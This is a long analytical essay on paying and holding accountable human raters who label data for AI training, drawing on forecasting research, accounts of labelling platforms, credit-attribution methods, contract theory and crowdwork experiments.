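If one person gives an event a 60% chance, another gives it a 100% chance, and it happens, they score 0.32 and 0, an average of 0.16. The average of their forecasts, 80%, scores 0.08. The difference of 0.08 is twice the variance of their forecasts, which is 0.04.

The process group's averaged forecast was worse than the outcome group's by 0.05, but its individual forecasters were worse by only 0.018. If both figures covered the same forecasts, the remaining 0.032 would have to come from the last term, so the variance would be 0.016 higher in the outcome group. A standard deviation of 20 points in the process group, for example, would correspond to about 24 in the outcome group. The forecasters judged by results would then have disagreed more with one another, even though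 their averaged forecast was more accurate.

This is only a rough inference. People chose which questions to answer, and the individual figure comes from a statistical model that adjusts for question difficulty, so the two figures don't cover exactly the same forecasts. A wider spread also isn't necessarily noise, because people who are free to use their own methods may find different relevant information, and combining it would improve the average. Analyzing the forecasts themselves could show how large the spread was and whether it grew over the season.

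When raters disagree for good reasons, the benefit for labelling depends on having many answers to combine. A developer who collects twenty labels per item might welcome such disagreement, but one who collects only one or two would get the disagreement and little of the benefit.

### When feedback on results teaches people something

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their tournament was a good place to learn from results. It had many questions with clear answers, and feedback arrived regularly. Whether labelling offers the same conditions depends on which outcome the employer uses.

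| Condition | Forecasting tournament | Labels checked with gold questions | Labels judged by a model's later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clear result | An event happened by the deadline or it didn't | Yes, if the trusted answer is right | A definite number, but one that depends on the training method too |
| Frequent feedback | About three accuracy scores a month | Possible within seconds | Only after a training run |
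| Many results to learn from | Up to 137 questions | As many as the company has trusted answers for | One per training run, however many labels went into it |
| A score that depends on one's own answer | Yes | Yes | Only slightly |

Where trusted answers exist, gold questions can meet all four conditions, sometimes better than the tournament did. Even then, feedback helps only if what a rater learns from one item applies to the next. The tournament used the same scoring rule throughout, but if a company keeps changing its guidelines, what a rater learned last month may be wrong today.

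The number of results matters because each one is partly luck. Suppose a rater tries two methods of checking answers, one that gives the right label 70% of the time and another that does so 60% of the time. If she tries each on 20 gold questions, the worse method has a roughly 30% chance of doing at least as well as the better one. With 200 gold questions for each method, the chance falls to about 2%.

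Now suppose ten raters run this test separately. After 20 questions with each method, about three of them will prefer the worse method or see no difference, so the team will apply different methods to the same items. After 200, nearly everyone will have settled on the better one. Outcome feedback could therefore make raters disagree more at first and less later on, which a short experiment would miss. (This assumes that one method is best for everyone. Forecasters with different sources of information might never converge.)

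If one item in twenty is a gold question, a rater has to label 8,000 items to try each method on 200 gold questions. A company could speed this up by using more gold questions during training. It could also tell raters which method works, but that would mean giving them guidance on process.

The length of the job also matters. Individual forecasters showed no measurable gain from outcome accountability on the early questions, even with 90 minutes of training and an accuracy score about every ten days. A rater hired for a three-week project, with one model score at the end, would leave before she could use what she learned from it.

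## How pay by the later performance of labels works

Published accounts of labelling platforms describe many ways of rewarding and penalizing raters, but none describes paying a rater based on a trained model's test score. Most platforms pay for time, and control quality through deadlines, reviews and the threat of losing work.

### What labelling platforms reward

Nieman Lab reports that Outlier, a platform owned by the data company Scale AI, and similar platforms pay by the hour for labelling data, drafting test prompts and grading a model's answers. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online jobs, the customer decides whether to approve and pay for a piece of work.

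Hourly pay often comes with conditions. The news site Bianet interviewed a communications expert, whom it called Victoria, who worked through such a platform for a leading AI laboratory. The client sharply cut the time allowed for each task, and workers got no pay for tasks that ran over. The number of workers also tripled, and Victoria went from billing twenty hours a week to three hours in her last two weeks. Team leaders rarely answered questions about changed guidelines, and her colleagues worried that a single poorly rated task could get them removed. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, which draws on more than 50 interviews with contractors for Outlier and its competitors, also mentions reduced pay for overtime. According to Infobae, the journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 workers, and nearly all described growing demands, less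 time per task and falling pay.

Quality seems to matter mainly because it determines who keeps getting work. Asian Labour Review's *The Human Cost of Training AI* describes algorithms that use workers' ratings and other metrics to match them with tasks. Outlier's *Community Guidelines* require diligent, timely and honest work, and list removal from tasks and disabled accounts among the penalties. Cook's *Scale AI platform offers US doctors up to $180 an hour* reports that Outlier can also withhold payment while it investigates a task and keep "some or all amounts accrued" if it finds a violation.

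Raters don't always find out what they did wrong. Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data* describes a worker who learned that his account had been closed through a message that gave no specific details. A screenwriter wrote in Longreads that she was hired for and dismissed from seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor, one of these companies, replied that it tries to give as much notice as possible when projects change. These reports come mostly from unhappy workers, so they show that such things happen but not how often.

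In the strict sense, pay by downstream performance needs a rule linking a model's score to a particular rater's reward, and none of these arrangements has one. A time limit rewards speed, and a reviewer's rating rewards agreement with the reviewer. A client may end a project because its model has stopped improving, but both careful and careless raters then lose their work.

Private schemes that pay raters this way could exist without being publicly known. Raters often have to sign confidentiality agreements, and project descriptions commonly leave out the final client, according to Dias (2026) in *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*. But Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) say in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that evaluating individual raters by a language model's later performance is infeasible, because developers mix data from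 many people and from AI systems. This suggests that such schemes are rare.

### From one label to one payment

Suppose 40 doctors each choose the better answer in 500 pairs, and the company wants to pay them by results. It would have to do the following:

1. Combine the 20,000 labels, perhaps with labels from other projects.
2. Train a reward model on them and use it to train a chatbot.
3. Test the chatbot on medical conversations and record its score.
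4. Estimate how much each doctor's labels contributed to the score.
5. Turn each estimate into a bonus.

The fourth step is the difficult one, since there is only one score and 40 doctors had a part in it. The simplest method is leave-one-out credit. Let $N$ be the whole group of raters, and let $v(S)$ be the test score of a model trained only on the labels of the raters in group $S$. The credit of rater $i$ is

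$$v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

which is the score with everyone's labels minus the score without hers.

This method undervalues raters whose labels carry the same information. Suppose there are only three doctors, and the company trains a separate model on the labels from each possible group of them.

| Doctors whose labels the company uses | Test score |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| A, or B, or both | 56 |
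| C | 52 |
| C with A, or with B, or with both | 58 |

Leaving out either A's or B's labels makes no difference because the other's are still there, so both get zero credit. C gets 2 points. The labels raised the score by 8 points, but the company has assigned only 2 of those points.

Shapley credit, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, deals with this by averaging over groups of every size:

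$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the chance that exactly the raters in $S$ come before rater $i$ if all raters join in random order. Doctor A adds 6 points if she joins before B and nothing if she joins after B, so her credit is 3. B also gets 3 and C gets 2, for a total of 8. Dividing credit this fairly requires a very large number of models. Forty doctors can form about 1.1 trillion groups, so a company would have to sample some of the joining orders and accept a rough estimate.

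Influence functions avoid the retraining. The company takes one trained model and estimates how its parameters would shift if a certain label counted slightly more, and how much that shift would raise or lower the model's error on the test questions. A rater's credit is the sum of these estimated effects across her labels. The approximation is meant for small changes, so it is less reliable for a large one such as removing 500 labels. It is also harder to trust when the labels train a reward model and the test measures a chatbot that the company trained afterwards.

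Leave-one-out and Shapley credit can discourage consistent labels, because under both methods a doctor earns less when a colleague's labels teach the model the same thing. Doctor A would get 6 points of credit if B weren't there, so A has a reason to label differently from B, whether or not the difference improves the model.

### How much of the score is luck

Two training runs on the same labels can produce different scores, because training usually starts from random values and presents the examples in random order. Suppose scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and a careful doctor's labels raise the expected score by 0.1 points more than a careless doctor's. The figures are invented, but 0.1 points is a plausible contribution for one person among 40.

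The company trains one model with the careful doctor's labels and another with the careless doctor's labels in their place. The difference between two scores has a standard deviation of $0.5\sqrt{2} \approx 0.71$, so the careful doctor comes out ahead with a probability of

$$\Phi\left(\frac{0.1}{0.71}\right) \approx 0.56$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A coin toss would favour her 50% of the time.

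More runs would help, but slowly. With $n$ runs for each doctor, the standard error of the difference between their averages is $0.5\sqrt{2/n}$. For a true difference of 0.1 to be two standard errors, the company needs

$$n = 2\left(\frac{2 \times 0.5}{0.1}\right)^2 = 200$$

runs per doctor. Even then, the measured difference would fall short of two standard errors about half the time. Leave-one-out credit for all 40 doctors at this precision would take 200 runs with everyone's labels and 200 without each doctor's, or 8,200 in total. A company could do this with small, cheap models, if it believed that the labels that help a small model also help the one it wants to sell.

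Careful labelling still matters. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces other researchers' results on how a model's performance depends on the share of noisy labels in its training data. The company can see the effect of label quality across the whole dataset but not how much each rater contributed to it, and Liu and colleagues consider it nearly impossible to assess a rater reliably from downstream results alone.

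By the same arithmetic, the model's score would reflect the care of a firm that supplies the whole dataset much more reliably than the care of one doctor. If the care of all 40 doctors together added 4 points, a single comparison would almost always show it. Even a 1-point improvement would show up in about 92% of single comparisons. Paying a labelling firm by the model's score could therefore be sensible where paying a doctor that way is not, although the firm would still need another way to judge its doctors individually. The earlier theories of pay by model accuracy that Liu and colleagues discuss also fit a supplier better than a rater, because they define effort as collecting more data and assume that the labels are correct.

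### Why a noisy measure calls for a weak incentive

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed linear contracts in 1987. The standard version of their model shows how strongly pay should depend on a noisy result. A rater puts in extra effort worth $e$ dollars to the company. The company observes only a measure of this value, $x = e + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is random error with variance $\sigma^2$. It pays her a fixed amount plus $b$ dollars for every dollar of $x$.

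The effort costs her $\tfrac{1}{2}ce^2$, so each further bit of care is more tiring than the last. She also dislikes risk, and would give up $\tfrac{1}{2}r$ times the variance of her pay to be rid of it. Another dollar's worth of effort earns her $b$ and costs her $ce$, so she stops at $e = b/c$. The joint gain to her and the company is then

$$\frac{b}{c} - \frac{b^2}{2c} - \frac{r b^2 \sigma^2}{2}$$

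The first term is the value of her effort, the second is what the effort costs her and the third is what the risk costs her. The sum is largest when

$$b = \frac{1}{1 + rc\sigma^2}$$

If the measure is perfect, or if she doesn't mind risk, $b$ is 1 and she receives the full value of her effort. The noisier the measure, the smaller $b$ should be, because the company has to compensate her for swings in pay that have nothing to do with her work.

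Suppose 0.1 points on the test are worth $1,000 to the company, $c$ is 0.001 and $r$ is 0.01. With a perfect measure, she would put in exactly $1,000 worth of extra effort.

| Measure of her contribution | Standard deviation of the error | Best $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| One run with her labels and one without | $7,071 | 0.002 |
| 200 runs with her labels and 200 without | $500 | 0.29 |
| A measure five times as precise again | $100 | 0.91 |

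In the first row, the best incentive is a fifth of a cent per dollar, which is practically a flat fee. If the company paid ten cents instead, it would get $100 worth of extra effort. But her pay would swing by about $700 because of luck, and she would want $2,500 to accept that risk.

This simplified model assumes the rater chooses only how much effort to put in, so it doesn't cover her trying a different method of judging or catering to the test. It is still useful for understanding label noise. A noisy measure does little harm if the company recognizes the noise and keeps the incentive small, but it causes problems if the company attaches a large reward to it.

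### Three routes from a noisy reward to noisy labels

Raters may make less effort if it hardly affects their pay. Suppose a doctor picks the better of two answers 90% of the time when she reads them carefully, and picks at random when she skims. Two doctors who are careful on 95% of pairs agree on about 79% of them. If both are careful on only 70% of pairs, they agree on about 66%. Each doctor will also contradict herself more often on repeated items, because a random pick matches her earlier one only half the time.

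Carelessness here comes from a weak incentive, not from judging raters by results as such. A flat fee also gives raters no financial reason to take care. Whether pay by downstream performance makes them more careless therefore depends on what it replaces. They would be more careless under it than with a reviewer who reads every rationale.

Even raters who are trying hard can learn from chance results. Suppose each of ten doctors tries a labeling method that really is 0.1 points better than her old one, and compares one training run under each method. The better method will appear worse to about four of them. If all ten act on what they saw, about half of the pairs of doctors will end up using different methods. A doctor who changes her method after every disappointing score will also disagree with her own earlier labels.

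A single score for the whole team makes this worse in one respect. If the score goes up by luck in a month when one doctor has begun to favour short answers and another has begun to favour long ones, both have a reason to continue.

The remaining route is for a doctor whose bonus depends on a test to guess what the test rewards. She may not know whose model it is, given the secrecy that Dias describes, and Liu and colleagues note that developers evaluate language models on dozens of metrics. One doctor may guess that the test rewards caution and another that it rewards direct advice. If caution and directness conflict in 150 of their 500 pairs, the two doctors will give opposite labels on all 150, and each will give the same labels again when shown the pairs a second time.

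Guessing doesn't always increase disagreement, however. If every doctor guesses that the test favours longer answers, their labels will agree more than before, but they will share the same error. The outcome depends on how much raters talk to one another. Outlier forbids contributors to share project information with each other or to discuss projects outside approved channels. There are good reasons for confidentiality, but such a rule also makes raters more likely to guess differently.

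In a test with repeated items, less effort would show up mainly as occasion noise, and different guesses mainly as stable differences between raters. Learning from chance could add to either. Raters probably also hurry and guess when their pay doesn't depend on how their labels later perform. A rater who loses her pay when she runs over time has a reason to hurry on the items that need thought, and one who fears being removed without explanation has to guess at the reasons. But the workers' accounts contain no measurements of their labels, so the effect of this hurrying and guessing on consistency is a conjecture.

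### Paying raters for repeating their own answers

*How Humans Help LLMs* looks for a substitute for downstream pay. In its model, a rater handles each pair carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise tosses a coin. She chooses $\eta$ herself, and the company can't see it. The company can have an expert label some of the same pairs, or it can slip some pairs into her work twice and see whether she repeats her choice. The chances of a match are

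$$\text{with the expert: } \frac{1+\bar c\,\eta}{2} \qquad \text{with herself: } \frac{1+(1-\delta)\eta}{2}$$

$\bar c$ measures how strongly careful raters and the expert favor the same answer, and $\delta$ measures how unstable a careful rater's judgment is. If a careful rater and the expert would each choose the more popular answer 75% of the time, $\bar c$ is 0.25. Liu and colleagues set $\delta$ at 0.02 in their main pay calculations, so a fully careful rater gives the same answer again 99% of the time.

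That value seems optimistic. In the small study of personal ChatGPT questions, participants repeated only 68% of their choices. If they were all fully careful, $\delta$ would be 0.64. The table shows how well each check separates a fully careful rater from one who is careful on 80% of pairs.

| Check | Matches if careful on all pairs | Matches if careful on 80% | Difference in percentage points |
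|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, $\bar c = 0.25$ | 62.5% | 60.0% | 2.5 |
| Repeats, $\delta = 0.02$ | 99.0% | 89.2% | 9.8 |
| Repeats, $\delta = 0.64$ | 68.0% | 64.4% | 3.6 |

Either way, the case against relying on experts is convincing. Liu and colleagues calculated the lowest error that any expert check could achieve on four real preference datasets. They used AI preference models to estimate how close the choices were when the data didn't show this directly. On three of the four datasets, an expert would have to check between 100 and 500 pairs per rater to bring the error down to a reasonable level. If a rater labels 1,000 pairs a week, an expert would have to redo several hundred of them, so the company could just as well have the expert do the labelling.

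The researchers then ask how to turn the matches into pay. Under a binary contract, the rater gets a bonus if she matches on at least a certain number of the $n$ checked pairs. Under a linear contract, her pay rises steadily with the share of matches. The standard of comparison is an ideal company that can see $\eta$ directly. As $n$ grows, the real company's disadvantage shrinks in proportion to

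$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \log n}} \text{ for the bonus} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{n} \text{ for linear pay}$$

Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 400 cuts the disadvantage to about 44% of its former size with a bonus and to 25% with linear pay. Liu and colleagues prove that no other contract can reduce it faster than $1/n$.

The bonus does worse because a calculating rater takes extra care only if it might carry her over the threshold. If she is comfortably above it, she relaxes until the risk of falling short begins to matter. She therefore always works fairly close to the threshold, where bad luck can still cost her the bonus, and the company has to pay her more overall to make up for that. Linear pay has no such threshold, because every further match is worth the same.

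Better checks help for the same reason as in Holmström and Milgrom's model. With linear pay, the disadvantage is inversely proportional to $n$ times the information in each check,

$$I = \frac{c^2}{1 - c^2\eta^2}$$

where $c$ is $\bar c$ for the expert and $1-\delta$ for repeats. For a rater who is careful on 90% of pairs, an expert check with $\bar c = 0.25$ needs about 66 times as many pairs as repeats do if $\delta$ is 0.02, but only about 2.2 times as many if $\delta$ is 0.64. Repeats still have the advantage, and they need no expert.

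These results depend on raters behaving as the model assumes. The datasets are real, but the formulas for what raters and companies want are assumptions, and the company has to know how much the rater dislikes effort to set the right pay. The weakest assumption is that a careless rater tosses a coin. A rater paid for repeating her answers could instead always choose the longer answer, which takes no thought and gives a perfect match every time. Her occasion noise would fall to zero but her labels would be of little use, so repeated items are a good measure of consistency as long as nobody's pay depends on them.

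### Bonuses for gold questions

Gold questions make that trick harder because the rater has to match a trusted answer instead of her own. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, by largely the same researchers, the company estimates a rater's commitment from her answers to $n$ gold questions and pays a bonus if the estimate is high enough.

Because the rater adjusts her effort to the test, the uncertainty in the bonus shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$, where $n$ is the number of gold questions. This is the same slow rate as before. If her behaviour were fixed, the risk of a wrong verdict would shrink exponentially as $n$ grew. The result now covers many kinds of label, including written answers whose quality follows a normal distribution. It again assumes upper and lower limits on pay and a risk-averse rater who finds each further improvement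 harder.

Liu and colleagues derive two requirements for gold questions. The questions should have clear answers, because a rater's choice on an evenly balanced pair shows little about how careful she was. They should also look like ordinary questions, so that she can't save her effort for them. To find such questions, the researchers used a reward model to select the pairs with the highest model confidence. On most of six preference datasets, the model's choice matched the recorded preference for more than 90% of the pairs in the top tenth by confidence.

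How many gold questions a company needs depends on what careless raters do, and the paper includes more than one possibility. In one version, a rater of commitment $\theta$ picks the first answer with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta(r_1-r_2)}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the true qualities of the answers. Someone with half the normal commitment then makes more mistakes on close pairs but still does well on obvious ones. If the qualities differ by 6, she is right 95% of the time, compared with 99.8% for a fully committed rater. With two gold questions she would get both right 91% of the time, so she has little reason to try harder. With 50 gold questions she would get them all right only 9% of the time, and a fully committed rater would do so 88% of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend a few tens of questions, up to about a hundred.

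Their own experiment used two gold questions. They recruited 90 people on Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and asked each to pick the safer answer in nine pairs. Everyone received a base payment, and those who got both gold questions right received a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, the gold questions were ordinary pairs with very clear answers. The other 45 saw the same two pairs with an added instruction to select a particular answer.

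| Type of gold question | Accuracy on the other seven pairs if both gold answers were right | If at least one was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pair with a clear answer | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Pair with an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

Both types identified better raters, and the ordinary pairs seem to have worked slightly better. But the gap of 11 percentage points is less than one question out of seven, and the two gaps differ by only about 4 points, which could easily be chance in groups this small. The instructions may also have penalized some careful people. One instruction was to select an answer that explained how to hurt a former partner on social media, even though the task was to choose the safer answer.

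The experiment also can't show whether the bonus improved anybody's labels, because everyone could earn it. It did test how well gold questions sort raters, but an incentive has to change what raters do.

A further limitation is that the bonus covers only questions with clear answers, on which raters mostly agree anyway. It doesn't cover the difficult pairs, where disagreement is common. A doctor who can tell at a glance which pairs are easy could work carefully on those, pick at random on the difficult ones and still collect her bonus.

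### Pay for agreement

Companies that want to pay for quality but have no trusted answers can pay each rater according to how her labels compare with those of her peers, an approach economists call peer prediction. Under the simplest rule, a rater earns a dollar whenever she and a randomly chosen colleague give the same label to the same item.

Agreement is a much less noisy result than a model's test score, but paying for it can reward labelers for using the same shortcut. Suppose two doctors compare pairs of answers that appear in random order, and they are paid for each pair on which they agree. The longer answer is better 60% of the time. If both judge every pair carefully, each is right 80% of the time, independently of the other, and they agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of pairs. If both just pick the longer answer, they always agree and earn almost half again as much, but each is right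 only 60% of the time.

Doctors can keep judging carefully under this rule if each expects the others to do the same. A doctor who starts always picking the longer answer while her colleague still judges carefully will match the colleague on only 56% of pairs, so she loses money. But once both have switched, a doctor who goes back to judging carefully loses money.

Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed an improved rule in 2013. It pays two raters when their labels match on the same item and deducts money when one rater's label on one item matches the other's label on a different item. Two people who judge carefully will match on unrelated items about half the time, so they earn 68 cents minus 50, or about 18 cents. People who always pick the first answer match on everything and earn nothing. Cohen's kappa similarly subtracts the agreement expected by chance.

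| What both doctors do | Accuracy | Agreement | Pay under the simple rule | Pay under the improved rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge every pair carefully | 80% | 68% | $0.68 | $0.18 |
| Always pick the first answer | 50% | 100% | $1.00 | $0.00 |
| Always pick the longer answer | 60% | 100% | $1.00 | $0.50 |

The improved rule removes the profit from giving the same label every time, but the last row shows that raters can still profit by following a cue that varies from item to item and that every rater can see, such as length, a confident tone or neat formatting. To catch raters who follow length, a company has to include some pairs where the longer answer is clearly worse, which means it needs trusted answers again.

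Paying labellers for agreement could therefore reduce noise but increase the error they share, whereas paying them by a model's later score might increase noise. Reviewer ratings on labelling platforms probably work similarly to pay for agreement, except that labellers always have to match the reviewer. Victoria's colleagues feared losing their work over one bad rating, so they had good reason to learn the reviewer's preferences.

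## Experiments on paying and questioning crowd workers

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned raters to be judged by either their results or their reasoning and then measured how consistently they labelled. The closest experiments on pay mostly compared a bonus for good work with a flat fee, and measured how much work people did or how accurate they were, rather than how much they agreed. The closest experiments on reasoning asked workers to explain their labels but did not grade the explanations. The insect experiments by Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen measured how well people repeated their own judgments, but paid everyone for accuracy.

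One advantage of the crowd experiments over most laboratory studies is that they used people who do small online jobs for money. Many took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where customers don't pay for work they reject, and each rejection lowers the worker's approval rating.

### Pay, effort and small bonuses

In 2009, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts published two experiments on Mechanical Turk. *Pay rates and subject performance in social science experiments* describes the tasks, putting images in order and finding words in a jumble of letters, as easy to check. Higher pay led people to do more work but not better work. People who earned more also thought the work was worth more, which may be why they were no more motivated than the others. A quota (pay for completing a set amount) produced better work for less money than a piece rate (pay for each item).

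Workers received the higher rates regardless of quality, so this is weak evidence about outcome accountability. It is better evidence against assuming that generous pay makes workers label carefully.

*Designing incentives for inexpert raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) tested a range of social and financial incentives on a task closer to labelling. Workers did content analysis, which means answering set questions about some material. They performed better than chance, but how much better depended heavily on the difficulty of the question.

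Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, count fourteen schemes in that experiment, four of which tied pay to performance. Two of the four described the money as a reward and two as a punishment, and they judged quality by either objectively correct answers or agreement with other workers. Of the four, only the punishment for disagreeing with others reliably affected performance. With so many schemes, at least one is fairly likely to appear effective by chance, so the result needs replication. The bonus was also tiny, at 3 cents on a base payment of 30 cents.

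### Bonuses for finding mistakes

Ho and colleagues tested larger bonuses. They inserted 20 spelling mistakes into an article of 500 to 700 words and asked 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers to find them. After everyone had accepted the job for 50 cents, the researchers randomly offered some workers no bonus, some a guaranteed extra dollar, and some an extra dollar if they found 75% of the mistakes that other workers found.

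Workers in both extra-dollar groups found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those offered no bonus. Each additional mistake cost about 36 cents with the conditional bonus and 77 cents with the unconditional one, because fewer than half of the workers earned the conditional bonus.

The unconditional dollar probably improved the work because workers feared having their work rejected and had more to lose when the job paid more. To test for this fear, the researchers promised half of the workers their pay if they found at least one mistake. With this guarantee, workers without a bonus found 1.5 fewer mistakes, and those with the unconditional dollar found 1.3 fewer.

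People on a flat fee had therefore been working as if someone would judge them by results, so comparing the conditional bonus with an ordinary flat fee understates the bonus's effect. The bonus improved results by 1.3 mistakes compared with an ordinary flat fee, but by about 2.8 compared with a flat fee that workers were sure to get. Raters on today's labelling platforms, many of whom fear removal, are probably closer to the workers on an ordinary flat fee, even when they are paid by the hour.

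Another experiment, with 585 new workers, varied the target for the dollar bonus. Some had to find 5 mistakes, and others had to find 25%, 75% or all of the mistakes that other workers found. The article had 20 mistakes, so 5 and 25% were practically the same target, but the workers did not know the total. Those with the 25% target found 1.9 more mistakes than those who had to find 5, who seem to have found about 0.8 fewer than workers with no bonus. Requiring workers to find all the mistakes did not reliably improve their results, perhaps because some gave up.

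Ho and colleagues explain these results by adding workers' beliefs to standard contract theory. In their model, a worker weighs the effort of doing better against her own guess about what quality will earn the money. A vague target may raise average quality by making people cautious, but it could also make their work less consistent, because workers who guess a lower standard will be less careful than those who guess a higher one. The experiments compared averages, so they don't show whether workers' results became more varied.

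Small bonuses had little effect. When the researchers offered 5 cents, 50 cents or a dollar for reaching the 75% target, each extra dollar of bonus was associated with workers finding 1.4 more mistakes, though the benefit shrank as the bonus grew. Shaw and colleagues offered a bonus of 3 cents, which was probably too small for them to detect much of an effect.

(The researchers used one-sided tests, which assume that a bonus can only help, so some of the individual results are weaker than they look. The 75% target did produce nearly the same improvement in both groups of workers, 1.3 mistakes in the first experiment and 1.2 in the second.)

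### The type of task that responds to pay

Ho and colleagues then tried three other tasks, again with a base payment of 50 cents and a possible bonus of a dollar. In one, people decided whether the images in each of twenty pairs were identical. In another, they typed out handwritten text, and in the third, they transcribed short recordings of speakers with heavy accents.

| Task | Workers | Result of a bonus for accuracy | Did people who took longer do better? |
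|---|---|---|---|
| Finding spelling mistakes | 1,000 in the first experiment | 1.3 more mistakes found, out of 20 | Yes, by 0.42 mistakes per minute |
| Comparing images | 800 invited | More correct answers than with any other payment | Yes, by 0.17 pairs per minute |
| Typing out handwriting | 220 | No reliable improvement | No |
| Typing out recordings | 400 | No reliable improvement | No |

Bonuses improved accuracy in the two tasks where extra effort seemed to help, but not in the other two. The handwriting was mostly too easy, since workers without a bonus already got 95.2% of the words right. The recordings were hard, and workers without a bonus were only 75.4% accurate, but this was because the accents were difficult to understand, and listening again does little to help with that.

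The researchers used time as a rough measure of effort, and their evidence about it is only correlational. People who take longer may be more conscientious, so slowing down a hasty worker might not bring the same benefit. Four tasks is also a very small sample. But the pattern fits Camerer and Hogarth's earlier review of 74 papers on laboratory experiments, which Ho and colleagues cite. The review found that payment for performance helped in tasks where greater effort improves the result, such as clerical work and remembering things.

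AI labelling includes tasks of each kind. A rater checking whether a chatbot's medical answer contradicts itself will probably catch more contradictions if she reads it twice. If she has no medical training, though, she may never learn whether the recommended dose is safe, however often she reads the answer. When one of two answers is obviously nonsense, almost every rater already picks the right one. Even where effort matters, raters may already be trying hard enough. The professionals in GDPval often disagreed despite spending nearly two hours on their first grading of a task, so a bonus for care might not have raised agreement much.

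Harris's experiment, which Ho and colleagues also describe, is the closest to ordinary rating. Workers judged the relevance of résumés, and performance bonuses improved their judgments and increased the time they spent. This suggests pay can matter for judgments as well as for finding mistakes, provided the employer has some standard for a good judgment.

Many labels have no such standard. *Pay rates and subject performance in social science experiments* notes that the studies with positive results all depended on being able to check the work objectively. They are therefore little evidence of whether a bonus would improve a rater's judgment of which of two sympathetic replies is kinder. Ho and colleagues suggest running a cheap pilot before paying bonuses. A few people do the task for a fixed fee, and the employer checks whether those who take longer do better. This is good advice, but the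 employer still needs trusted answers to score the pilot.

### When better labels agree less

The experiments by Ho and colleagues measured accuracy rather than agreement, but the two are related for yes-or-no questions. On an item that 80% of workers get right, two workers answering independently agree 68% of the time. If a bonus raises the share who get it right to 90%, agreement rises to 82% ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$).

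On an item that most workers get wrong, the same incentive can lower agreement. Suppose only 10% of raters notice a dangerous instruction hidden in the last paragraph of a chatbot answer. Two raters then agree 82% of the time, usually because both missed the danger. If a bonus makes raters read more carefully and 40% notice the instruction, agreement falls to 52%, although the labels are much more accurate.

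The net effect on agreement depends on the mix of items. Half of the image pairs in the experiment contained a small difference that hasty workers could easily miss, so we would need the individual answers, not just the higher average accuracy, to know whether agreement rose or fell. A company that tries bonuses should also check the individual answers before it treats lower agreement as a reason to stop.

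### Asking for reasons without grading them

An employer who asks for reasons but never looks at them is not using process accountability, because nobody evaluates the reasoning.

In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues proposed requiring a rationale for every rating. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020), an extended account of the work, covers more than 10,000 judgments from Mechanical Turk. Workers rated how relevant web pages were to a search topic. In one version of the task they gave only a rating, and in another they also copied two or three sentences from the page to support it.

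The workers who had to supply an excerpt gave more accurate ratings, measured against judgments from TREC, a long-running American programme for evaluating search engines. The researchers ignored the excerpts when they made this comparison, so the request must have changed how people rated. It cost little time among workers who had completed at least 20 of the tasks, who took 29 seconds with a rationale and 27 without. (People who find a task slow or tedious may leave before the twentieth, so the time for a typical newcomer could be longer.)

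Other kinds of rationale take longer. Kutlu and colleagues mention a 2007 study by Zaidan and others in which annotators highlighted the most important words and phrases behind their verdict on a film review, which doubled the time they took.

The researchers offer several reasons why the request might help. Workers have to read the page to find a supporting passage. Inventing a plausible rationale for a random answer may take as much effort as doing the job honestly. Workers may also expect somebody to check. Only the last reason resembles process accountability, because it depends on what workers think will happen to their rationales.

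An experiment could separate the effect of asking raters for a rationale from the effect of evaluating it. Some raters would give no rationale, some would write one after a credible promise that nobody would read it, and some would write one for a reviewer whose grade affected their pay. The difference between the last two groups would be the effect of process accountability. If raters labeled some items more than once, the experiment could also show whether the request or the grade makes them more self-consistent, which can't be determined from their accuracy against TREC's judgments.

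Experiments that ask workers for reasons often change other things at the same time. Kutlu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Hosseini and others (2012), in which the more elaborate version of a relevance task required workers to enter the first word of the sentence that had settled their decision. When three judgments per page were combined, accuracy was 82%, compared with 75% in the simple version. But the elaborate version also had an additional test question and tried to attract people who knew the topic, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from asking for the word.

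In the pilot for the rationale study, the researchers collected eight judgments of each page in both versions of the task, and one of the authors also judged the pages without seeing the other ratings. The workers agreed with one another and with the author, but not with the official answers from TREC. The researchers never found out why, and used a different set of official answers for the main study. If they had paid workers for matching the first set, careful workers would have lost money. Kutlu and colleagues point out that it might have been possible to explain the disagreement if the official judges had written down their reasons.

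### Arguments between workers

Some researchers have also shown workers each other's reasons. In MicroTalk, a 2016 system by Drapeau and others, workers first justify their answer using the guidelines from their training. They then see an argument for the opposite answer and decide whether to change their minds. According to Kutlu and colleagues, this generally made the crowd more accurate, but the justifications were so expensive that Drapeau and others got better results by spending the same budget on more labels.

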